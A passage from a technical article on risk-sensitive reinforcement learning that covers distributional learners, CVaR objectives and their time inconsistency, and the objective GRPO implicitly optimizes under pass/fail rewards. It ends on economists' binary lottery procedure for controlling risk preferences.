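Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) made this precise in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by giving an ordinary learner and a distributional learner the same experience and comparing their estimates after every update. In the example above, the ordinary learner's target is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675. The distributional learner's target has the same mean, and dividing the probability at 1.15 between 1.1 and 1.2 doesn't change that mean. If the learners start with equal means, their means stay equal, so agents that choose by the mean always make the same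 choices.

The proofs cover learners that store a separate entry for every situation and action, including some that use C51's fixed levels, and Lyle and colleagues extend the result to some linear models. With deep networks, the two kinds of learner can behave differently, but an agent that chooses actions by their mean return still aims to maximize expected return, however much it learns about the rest of the distribution.

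### Changing the attitude by distorting the quantiles

The designer changes the risk attitude by changing how the agent uses the distribution. With IQN, this only requires changing how the agent draws the levels. If it draws u only between 0 and τ, instead of uniformly from 0 to 1, the average of the outputs is the CVaR.

In the running example, the gamble's quantile is 0 for levels up to 0.5 and 1 above that. If levels are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the gamble's value is 0.5, so the agent gambles. If they are drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.8, the value falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the agent takes the sure 0.4, even though its learned distribution is the same. Dabney and colleagues also used a distortion called Wang(η), which shifts the levels up or down along a bell curve. With η = 1.5, the agent is strongly risk-seeking and values the gamble at 0.93. Distorting the levels in this way applies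 the probability weighting of Yaari's theory inside a trained network.

They tested such distortions on six games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. The distortions included two risk-averse ones, the risk-seeking Wang(1.5), and CPW(0.71), a weighting function that economists had fitted to human choices. They measured the ordinary average score.

Both risk-averse settings clearly beat the neutral agent at Asterix and Assault. The neutral agent was already very strong at these games. In one full training run, it scored 342,016 points at Asterix, compared with 8,503 for a human player, and 29,091 at Assault, compared with 742. The more cautious setting, CVaR with τ = 0.1, did somewhat worse than the neutral agent at Q*bert and Space Invaders. Wang(1.5) did significantly worse than the neutral agent on three of the six games, and CPW(0.71) performed almost the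 same as the neutral agent.

It is odd that a cautious agent had the highest average score, since a neutral agent at its optimum achieves the highest possible value of the average it maximizes. Dabney and colleagues left the reason open, but suggested that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more points in many games. The experiment shows that distortion changes behavior, but it is weaker evidence about risk attitudes, because an average score doesn't show whether an agent gave up points for safety.

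*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also holds that distributional learning supplies the distribution, while a separate objective has to encode the risk attitude.

### When the best plan changes midway

Dabney and colleagues' agent reapplies its distortion at every step. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that they did not analyze the theoretical properties of the resulting policies. A two-step example is enough to show a real problem here.

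Suppose a coin flip first gives the agent 1 or 0. The agent then chooses between the sure 0.4 and the running gamble, and the designer wants the highest CVaR of the total with τ = 0.5. If the agent always takes the sure option, its total is 0.4 or 1.4, and the worst half of cases averages 0.4. Now suppose it gambles after losing the flip and takes the sure 0.4 after winning. After a loss, its total is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a win it is 1.4. The worst half of cases averages 0.5, so this plan has the higher CVaR.

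But suppose the agent loses the flip and then applies the same CVaR to what remains. The gamble now scores 0, because the worst half of its cases are all losses, while the sure option scores 0.4. The agent abandons its plan and takes the sure 0.4, which lowers its score under the original CVaR from 0.5 to 0.4.

Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a condition for avoiding it. If two plans give the same immediate reward, and the agent will rate the first at least as highly as the second in every situation it could face next, then it must rate the first at least as highly now. CVaR of the total return violates this condition.

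An agent that distorts the return distribution at every step therefore doesn't maximize the CVaR of the whole episode. In 2022 Lim and Malik showed that it needn't maximize a step-by-step version of CVaR either. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) cite this result as a reason for new methods. Such an agent will often be cautious, but its designer can't say exactly which objective it maximizes.

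One solution is exponential utility, under which reward the agent has already earned doesn't change how it ranks its options. With λ = −1, the agent takes the sure 0.4 after a win and after a loss, so it never revises its plan. But the designer has to accept the same risk aversion however much the agent has already earned.

Another approach is to define the objective step by step. The agent works backward from the end, replacing each uncertain future with its CVaR. This is time-consistent, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that it compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step. Suppose ten coin flips each pay 1 or 0, and τ = 0.5. The worst half of the possible totals averages about 3.8. Working backward, the agent assumes each flip will pay 0 and values all ten at zero, so it would trade each flip for a guaranteed 0.1.

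### Keeping a running total

The solution that most recent work builds on keeps the original CVaR objective and gives the agent one more piece of information. Bäuerle and Ott proposed it in 2011. It rests on a formula for CVaR in terms of a threshold b:

CVaR(R) = maximum over b of { b − (1/τ) E[max(b − R, 0)] }.

The term max(b − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the total return R falls below b. For a fixed b, the agent only has to keep its average shortfall small. The best action for doing so depends on how far the agent still is from b, so the designer adds a running total of past rewards to its observations.

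In the two-step example, the best threshold is 1. After losing the coin flip, the agent is 1 short, and it gambles as planned because the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.5, while the sure option would leave 0.6. After a win, it has already reached the threshold and is indifferent. The average shortfall over the whole episode is 0.25, so the formula gives 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the value of the best plan.

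An agent trained to maximize CVaR is risk-neutral about total rewards below the threshold and indifferent to differences above it. It is cautious only about gambles whose outcomes could fall on either side of the threshold.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) worked out which objectives an agent can optimize in this way. Dynamic programming, the principle behind value-based methods, finds a good policy by improving one decision at a time. Without the running total, it can optimize only linear and exponential utility functions, a result they credit to Marthe and colleagues. With the running total, which they call stock, it can optimize any utility function of the total return if episodes have a fixed maximum length and rewards are not discounted.

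They also proved that two conditions are necessary. The first is that an agent that prefers policy A to policy B from every possible starting point must also prefer A when the starting point is random. CVaR violates this condition, as in the coin flip example, but the average shortfall below a fixed threshold satisfies it. The method therefore searches over thresholds and solves an easier problem for each one.

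The second condition is that, with discounting, the agent's preferences must stay the same when every return is multiplied by the discount factor γ. Average shortfall also meets this condition, but exponential utility does not, because an agent with constant absolute risk aversion is more willing to accept a gamble when the stakes are smaller.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) handles discounting by letting the policy depend on the time step as well. This allows general forms of discounting with a family of risk objectives, the optimized certainty equivalents, that includes CVaR and exponential utility. For tasks without an end, the paper proves a performance bound for an agent that follows its risk preferences up to a planning horizon and is risk-neutral after that.

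Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep-network agent on these principles and trained it in small grid worlds. One grid had a safe exit with a reward of 1 and a risky exit with a reward of 3, surrounded by cells that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. In each of 30 runs, they trained the agent once and then changed only τ, which sets the agent's starting stock. At low τ the agent went to the safe exit, and as τ rose it took the risky one more often. A designer can therefore choose the risk attitude after training.

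In another grid, Ávila Pires and colleagues made the agent risk-seeking by having it maximize the average return over the best fraction τ of cases. Safe cells gave a reward of 1, and risky cells gave 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The riskiest path could return almost 4.5 but averaged about 2.2, while the safe path returned almost 3. With τ at 0.1 or below, the agent gambled for the maximum and got it about one time in eight, as the odds imply. Once an early gamble failed, the maximum was out of reach and the agent moved at random, because its objective no longer favored any action. Ávila Pires and colleagues think such agents could be useful in searching for new algorithms, where one exceptional result is very valuable and bad ones can be discarded.

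The method has practical weaknesses. Errors in the learned distribution sometimes led the cautious agent to pick a poor threshold, after which it moved at random and earned nothing. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* points out that rewards are also sparse in Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, where the agent gets little feedback during an episode because its shortfall is determined only at the end.

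### Blindness to success

An agent may fail to learn the policy its objective favors, even when the objective is right. CVaR training, for example, discards most of its data, starting with the successes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

The main example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes. If the guard is there, the agent loses another 32 points on average, and sometimes far more. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route is best for the worst 5% of cases.

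The standard CVaR method of Tamar and colleagues never learned the long route. During training the agent took that route in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes ranked among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. In most updates, the agent met no guard and never found the target in any of the worst episodes, so each had a return of −32. The quantile v was then also −32, so every weight R − v was zero and the policy didn't change.

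Greenberg and colleagues proved that an agent can get stuck like this for a very long time. Suppose the worst 25% of returns are identical, the method trains on the worst 5%, and each batch has 400 episodes. The chance that any of a million updates trains on a higher return is less than one in ten million. Pass/fail rewards easily produce such identical low returns, because every failure scores 0. In the maze, larger batches didn't help, and starting from a risk-neutral policy only encouraged the short route.

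*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still treats discarded episodes and vanishing gradients as central problems for CVaR training. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes the opposite approach, a risk-seeking policy gradient that trains only on episodes above a chosen quantile, so the agent learns only from its successes.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, separates bad returns caused by bad conditions from those caused by bad actions, because a cautious agent should prepare for bad conditions while still learning from good actions. CeSoR therefore trains on nearly all episodes at first and narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, it runs more episodes under bad conditions, such as frequent and expensive guards, and reweights those episodes to correct for the oversampling.

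In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training combined both parts. Gradual narrowing alone let it see the long route succeed, but it still preferred the short one. With only the extra bad conditions, it still ignored successful episodes.

In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than that of the other methods. It also kept a larger distance and braked less often. By the same measure of average cost in the worst episodes, the standard CVaR method did worse than an agent trained to ignore risk. CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder when the agent learns from the real world.

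## The view that group normalization builds in a risk attitude

GRPO has no risk parameter like λ or τ, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still changes what it maximizes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) independently derive the new objective for pass/fail rewards. It is a curved function of the success rate. The derivation is sound. A curved utility function represents a risk attitude, but this curve applies to success rates and not to payoffs, so it has much less to do with gambles than its shape suggests.

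### From advantages to an objective

Suppose a model solves a prompt with probability p, and its group of answers is so large that the mean and standard deviation of their rewards match the true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). With mean-centering alone, an answer with reward r gets the advantage r − p. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so training follows ∇p, the gradient of the success rate, on average.

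GRPO divides each of these advantages by √(p(1 − p)). The divisor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the average update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

By the chain rule, a training rule that climbs h(p) has the average update h′(p)∇p, where h′ is the slope of h. GRPO's induced objective must therefore have the slope 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the function with that slope is

h(p) = 2 arcsin √p,

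where arcsin is the inverse sine in radians. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. Over a whole training set, GRPO climbs the average of this function across prompts, while mean-centering climbs the average success rate.

The derivation assumes that every update uses freshly sampled answers. It also leaves out the KL penalty and clipping, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant brings the objective closer to p.

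Statisticians have used the arcsine function for decades because it keeps sampling noise about the same size across different values of p. An estimate of p from 64 samples has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when p is 0.5, but less than 3 when p is 0.05. For 2 arcsin √p, the standard error is about 0.125 in both cases. GRPO's objective therefore measures progress on each prompt relative to the noise in estimating it, which is a reason for the curve unrelated to risk. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

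### Other divisors give other curves

Davis and Recht prove a more general result. If an answer's weight depends only on whether it is right and on how many other answers in its group are right, then training does gradient ascent on some function of p, the probability of a right answer. The slope of that function is the average difference between the weight of a right answer and the weight of a wrong one.

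One such method is rejection sampling, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the right ones with equal weight. If the program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right answers, the average update is exactly the gradient of log p. With a fixed total number of samples, the objective is only close to log p. Dividing GRPO's mean-centered rewards by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the objective approximately the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

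The next table shows how much each objective increases, for large groups, when training raises a success rate by five percentage points. The increase from 50% to 55% is scaled to 1.

| Training rule | h(p) | 5% to 10% | 50% to 55% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering only | p | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 3.7 | 1 | 3.7 |
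| Rejection sampling | log p | 7.3 | 1 | 0.6 |

A designer can also start from the curve, h. Thrampoulidis and colleagues multiply each GRPO advantage by h′(p̂)√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the fraction of correct answers in the group. This takes about one line of code.

The choice of training prompts also changes the curve. The developers of the reasoning model Kimi 1.5 sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − p̂. Combined with GRPO's advantages, this sampling maximizes arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), which is concave everywhere. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a prompt's sampling weight multiplies the slope of h. A developer can therefore change the supposed risk attitude without changing the advantages.

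### Reading the curve as a risk attitude

The slope of GRPO's curve is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 2, and rises to about 4.6 at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. The curve is therefore concave below p = 0.5 and convex above it. An agent with this curve as its utility function would be risk-averse about low values and risk-seeking about high ones. This suggests that GRPO makes a model cautious on hard prompts and reckless on easy ones.

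The comparison works if the "gamble" is a spread of success rates across prompts. Suppose a model solves half of its prompts 5% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. GRPO's large-group objective gives this model the same score as one that solves every prompt 9.4% of the time, which is below the 10% average. If the success rates are 85% and 95%, the equivalent uniform rate is 90.6%, which is above the 90% average.

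Spreading success rates across prompts symmetrically around 50% doesn't change the score. A model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half scores the same as a model that solves every prompt half the time. Under log p, the first model would score minus infinity.

So GRPO has something like a risk attitude toward variation in success rates across prompts. This does not establish whether it has one toward randomness in the environment or in the model's own sampling.

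### Small groups flatten the curve

The arcsine function is the limit for large groups. For a group of any size G in which k answers are right, Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update equals

√(k(G − k))/G × (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers),

where "gradient" means the gradient of log π for an answer. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. For mean-centering alone, the factor is the square of the standard deviation.

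Groups that produce no update, which Bay and Yearick call silent, are most common at success rates near 0% or 100%, where the arcsine curve is steepest. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight produces on average 54% of the large-group update, compared with 93% at a 50% success rate. Reaching 95% takes 69 answers per prompt at a 5% success rate and 11 at 50%. Mean-centering alone also loses some of its update in small groups, but it loses the same fraction at every success rate, so its objective remains a straight line.

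With groups of eight, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% therefore counts only about 1.3 times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, instead of 1.9 times. With groups of two or three, GRPO's objective is exactly linear in the success rate, because every group containing both successes and failures has the same standard deviation, and dividing by it multiplies all updates by the same constant. It is odd to call this effect a risk attitude when it disappears if a developer samples three answers instead of 64.

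The weight each prompt gets also depends on how the program handles silent groups, in which every answer receives the same reward. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements. If the replacements come from other prompts, the shape of the curve stays the same, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. If the program redraws answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets about three times its former weight at G = 8, while one with a 50% success rate keeps almost the same weight.

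Bay and Yearick estimated the size of these effects on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, using the success rate of the language model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each problem. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total size of the updates under mean-centering alone and 24.7% under GRPO. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

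With groups of eight, about 44% of groups would produce no update. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%. The 11.2% of problems with success rates of exactly 0 or 1 would never produce an update.

They also ran a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, whose starting success rates came from Big-Math. With groups of eight, extreme prompts received 14.3% of the updates under mean-centering and only slightly more, 17.0%, under GRPO. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 99% under GRPO and 88% under mean-centering.

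Each artificial prompt had its own parameter, so improving one never made another worse. Both methods were heading for 100% on every prompt and differed only in speed. Some of that difference may come from GRPO's longer steps rather than the extra weight on hard prompts. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it makes GRPO's steps at least twice as long on every mixed group at the same learning rate.

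### Gambles within a prompt and trade-offs between prompts

Suppose a model can answer a prompt using either of two methods, one that passes 50% of the time and one that passes 40% of the time. If it uses the first method with probability q, its success rate is p = 0.4 + 0.1q. Any increasing function h(p) is highest at q = 1. Mean-centering, GRPO and rejection sampling each maximize such a function, so they all push the model toward the first method. Davis and Recht make the general point that, for a single question, maximizing any increasing h is equivalent to maximizing p.

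GRPO's curve transforms the success rate, which is already an average over outcomes, whereas a utility function transforms each payoff before averaging. The curve can't make a lower chance of passing more attractive than a higher one. This argument holds only when rewards are exactly 0 or 1, because with graded rewards the standard deviation no longer depends only on the success rate.

A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would also reach the same optimum under every increasing h, a success rate of 1 on every prompt. Davis and Recht compare the choice of h to the choice between two standard loss functions for training classifiers, which usually lead to similar results. They see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself.

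The curve affects the best policy only when doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another. Suppose that writing long solutions raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10% but lowers it on a moderate problem from 57% to 50%, and that the model can't adapt the length to the problem. Mean-centering favors short solutions because their average success rate is higher, 31% against 30%. On the arcsine scale, long solutions gain 0.192 on the hard problem and lose only 0.140 on the moderate one, so GRPO favors long solutions if its groups are large, and groups of 64 are large enough. With groups of eight, the gain is about 0.120 and the loss about 0.130, so GRPO favors short solutions.

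GRPO's preference is closer to a preference about inequality than to an attitude to risk. A government that spends more on its weakest schools, even though this lowers the national average, makes a similar choice, and we couldn't predict from that choice how it would bet on a coin flip. GRPO's preference isn't a consistent aversion to inequality either, because it reverses when the success rate is above 50%.

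### Whether the shape of the curve matters in practice

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method called MaxRL, which divides the mean-centered rewards by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, a right answer gets an advantage of +3 and a wrong one gets −1. As the group grows, the objective approaches log p, where p is the probability of a right answer, so MaxRL puts much more weight than GRPO on hard prompts and much less on easy ones.

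In one experiment, small models learned to find paths through computer-generated mazes. GRPO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 16, and a mean-centered method with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with four. In another experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of grade-school math problems. GRPO and mean-centering reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

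During training, both GRPO and mean-centering drove the success rates of individual prompts toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over a broad range. The convex upper half of GRPO's objective would favor such a split, but convexity can't be the main cause, because mean-centering has a linear objective and produced the split too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts may contribute to a loss of variety in the answers when a dataset contains many such prompts.

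*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) kept GRPO's division but reduced the weight of groups with many right answers, which lowers the slope of h at high success rates. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with groups of eight, the share of math problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and accuracy on a single attempt did not fall. Together with the MaxRL results, this is decent evidence that the weighting of easy and hard prompts affects what a model learns.

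Comparisons between GRPO and mean-centering are less consistent. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO, which uses mean-centering and also drops the normalization by answer length, reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

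*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% without division by the group's standard deviation and 60% with it, while a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 84% without it and 86% with it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that, after subtracting the group's mean, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by the group's.

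Noise may explain some of the poor results. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that when GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, it also magnifies random error in the update. The lower bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so the prompts that get the most extra weight also have the least reliable updates.

Overall accuracy can't show whether normalization changed the balance between easy and hard prompts, because two models with the same average may have solved different problems.

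### Normalization as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the size of each step. In their account, the objective is still the average success rate.

The gradient at a point describes the slope only near that point. If the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot, so optimization methods commonly take shorter steps where the curvature is high. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 therefore have low curvature, and training can safely take longer steps on them.

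The curvature can rise as the model moves away from its starting point. Ge and colleagues prove a bound on the curvature over the whole neighborhood that a step might cover, and this bound shrinks only in proportion to the standard deviation. This leads to GRPO's rule of dividing by the standard deviation, whereas the curvature at the starting point alone might suggest dividing by the variance. In real training runs, Ge and colleagues found a moderate correlation of about 0.41 between a prompt's variance and a measure of its curvature at the same point in training.

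They also prove a better guarantee on convergence speed for GRPO than for the unnormalized method when the reward standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A training set of prompts that the model solves half the time would not meet this condition, since each prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. The proof also assumes exact gradients, which excludes the noise problem that *RAGEN-2* describes.

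The proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles, so that training on one prompt has no effect on another. There are then no trade-offs between prompts, and the curve h does not affect the best policy. The proof therefore covers only the case in which the two accounts agree. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients were nearly at right angles at the start of training but less so later.

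When prompts compete, the induced objective remains even if the division is described as a step size. An ordinary adaptive step size changes how fast training reaches the optimum but not where the optimum is. GRPO uses a different factor for each prompt, so updates that would cancel under mean-centering alone may no longer cancel, as in the example of long and short solutions. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that such a prompt-dependent factor also breaks a convergence guarantee that holds without it.

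Experiments by Ge and colleagues support the claim about speed. On grade-school math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO and the unnormalized method performed similarly for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap later narrowed. These leads were in average success rate, which the unnormalized method optimizes, so a difference in objectives alone can't explain them.

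When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on problems it could mostly solve already, the methods' final results differed by no more than the variation between runs. Both accounts predict this, the adaptive-step account because normalization can help only if the prompts that still contribute to training differ in their variance, and the induced-objective account because a model that solves nearly everything faces few trade-offs.

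### An experiment to separate the two accounts

IS-GRPO, a method from Ge and colleagues, is useful for such a test. It uses GRPO's normalized steps but samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt with a small standard deviation therefore gets longer steps but fewer of them. These two effects cancel, so the average update points in the same direction as under mean-centering, and IS-GRPO optimizes the average success rate even though its steps are normalized.

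The fourth method is the reverse combination, which uses mean-centering alone and draws prompts in inverse proportion to their standard deviation. This sampling makes the average update follow the arcsine objective.

| | Climbs the average of p | Climbs the average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | Mean-centering | Mean-centering, with prompts drawn in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
| Normalized steps | IS-GRPO | GRPO |

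An experimenter would train all four methods on prompts that compete for the model's limited capacity, continue until the success rates stop changing, and compare the final rates prompt by prompt. If the induced objective matters, the two methods on the right should end with higher success rates on hard prompts and a lower overall average than the two on the left. If normalization affects only the step size, all four should reach the same final rates, with the methods in the bottom row reaching them sooner.

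The groups should contain about 64 answers, because with eight the curve is almost too flat to detect. The experimenter would also need to tune each method's learning rate separately, so that a method doesn't seem better only because it takes longer steps.

Ge and colleagues ran three of the four methods on the mostly solved training set, where IS-GRPO did somewhat better than mean-centering, especially early on. But IS-GRPO also stops drawing prompts that the model always solves, so it wastes fewer samples. This could explain its lead even if the normalized steps don't help.

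## The view that pass/fail rewards leave risk attitude undetermined

When an answer can only pass or fail, a cautious agent and a reckless one both do best by maximizing the chance of passing, so training on such rewards favors neither. The proof takes one line. Economists have used the result for decades to design experiments, but their attempts to make it work with people have had mixed success.

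### Why curvature drops out

Suppose the return of an episode is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. An agent with the utility function U has an expected utility of

(1 − p)U(0) + pU(1) = U(0) + p[U(1) − U(0)].

This is linear in p and increases with p for every agent that prefers passing to failing, so every such agent ranks policies by p. Risk aversion and risk-seeking depend on the values of U at rewards between 0 and 1, which don't appear in the formula.

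In the running example, the sure 0.4 separated cautious agents from bold ones, but a pass/fail reward is always 0 or 1, so no option can guarantee 0.4. The nearest equivalent is the earlier choice between a method that passes 40% of the time and one that passes 50% of the time. The square-root agent, the risk-neutral agent and the agent with U(x) = x² all have U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1, so all three give the two methods expected utilities of exactly 0.4 and 0.5 and choose the second.

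An observer can't infer an agent's risk attitude over reward from its behavior on pass/fail tasks, and a developer can't use such tasks to train a particular attitude. If the developer replaces each reward r with an increasing function U(r), the average update becomes [U(1) − U(0)]∇p, where p is the probability of passing. The update's direction stays the same, and only its length changes. Under GRPO, even the length stays the same. With two right answers out of eight, rewards of 7 and −3 give advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, just as rewards of 1 and 0 do.

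Training could change a model's risk attitude even if pass/fail rewards leave it undetermined. Training on math problems alters parameters that the model also uses when it chooses between investments, so the model could become more or less cautious about money. The rewards would not correct a shift in either direction.

The result requires the total return to have only two possible values. An agent that answers 100 questions in one episode and earns a point for each correct one has 101 possible returns, even though each question is pass/fail. Discounting also violates the condition, because a pass at step 5 then gives a higher return than a pass at step 10. The result concerns gambles in reward, so a pass mark set in dollars can still affect how the agent gambles with money.

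### Agents that don't maximize expected utility

An agent that distorts probabilities values a pass/fail gamble at w(p), where p is the probability of passing and w is the agent's weighting function. If w always rises with p, the agent still ranks policies by p. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, prove a version of this for people who report their beliefs. Their proof also requires that people treat a chance of a chance as a single chance, so that a 50% chance of a 60% chance counts as 30%.

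Pass/fail rewards leave risk attitude undetermined because, of two pass/fail gambles, the one with the higher pass probability p gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. Economists say it dominates the other. Risk attitudes matter only when neither gamble dominates, as in a choice between a certain 0.4 and a coin flip that pays 1 or 0.

The next table applies several risk criteria to pass/fail gambles. The probability-weighting agent uses the weighting function w(p) = p^1.5, so it weights a 50% chance at about 0.35.

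| Criterion | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Probability weighting | 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Asymmetric errors, κ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average minus twice the variance | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 |

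The numbers in the first four rows differ, but each row rises from left to right. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction τ of cases, never falls, but it stays at 0 until p exceeds 1 − τ, because until then those cases are all failures. Above that point it equals (p − 1 + τ)/τ. With τ = 0.05, an agent that maximizes CVaR is therefore indifferent between passing 10% and 90% of the time. The risk-seeking version, which averages over the best fraction τ of cases, reaches its maximum at p = τ and stays there. An agent that cares only about its best 10% of cases therefore has no incentive to improve on a 10% success rate.

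The last row is a real exception. The average minus c times the variance is p − cp(1 − p). With c = 2, certain failure scores 0 and a 10% chance of passing scores −0.08. The agent prefers certain failure to any success rate below 50%. Gradient training that starts below a 25% success rate would push the rate down to zero, because the score falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25.

The problem here is the mean–variance criterion, as it was in the example of the agent that would pay to get rid of a free lottery ticket. With pass/fail rewards, the variance penalty causes this problem only when its coefficient c is greater than 1. A penalty on the standard deviation is worse because, at any strength, it makes certain failure better than a small enough chance of success.

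Applying a criterion to all returns together also differs from applying it to each prompt separately. An expected-utility agent's score over a training set depends only on its average success rate. But if a developer computes a certainty equivalent for each prompt and averages them, the result is a curved function of each success rate, and trade-offs between prompts reappear, as they did with GRPO.

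### Paying people in lottery tickets

Economists found the two-outcome result while looking for a way to remove risk attitudes from experiments. Theories of auctions and bargaining often make different predictions for risk-neutral and risk-averse people. If participants don't behave as a theory predicts for risk-neutral people, the theory might be wrong or the participants might be risk-averse.

The remedy, now called the binary lottery procedure, is to pay people in lottery tickets for a single prize. If each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, the running example becomes a choice between 40 tickets for certain and a coin flip for 100, which give a 40% and a 50% chance of the same prize. Anyone who wants the prize should be risk-neutral in tickets and take the coin flip, however much they dislike gambling with money.

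Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf independently proposed it and put it into practice in 1979. *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* (Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut, 2008) describes a version in which the experimenter can also convert points into chances of winning along a curve, so that people act as if they had a risk attitude the experimenter chose. The paper's derivation allows utility to depend on things besides the prize, such as the person's existing wealth, as long as those things are the same whether the person wins or loses.

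An experiment reported in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) shows why that condition matters. Pairs of players bargained through computer terminals over how to divide the tickets. Each player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize, and if they failed to agree, neither won anything. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicted an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes were, because doubling a prize only changes the scale of a player's utility.

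In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize split the chance of winning almost equally, with an average gap of 2.5 percentage points. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got a chance about 35 points higher than the other's. A gap of 50 points would have equalized their expected winnings. The players who knew both prizes evidently cared about how the two payoffs compared as well as about their own chances, so "win" and "lose" no longer fully described the outcomes.

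### Whether people become risk-neutral in tickets

The early evidence came mostly from auctions with four bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. In theory, risk-neutral people should bid three quarters of what the item is worth to them, and risk-averse people should bid more because a higher bid raises their chance of winning.

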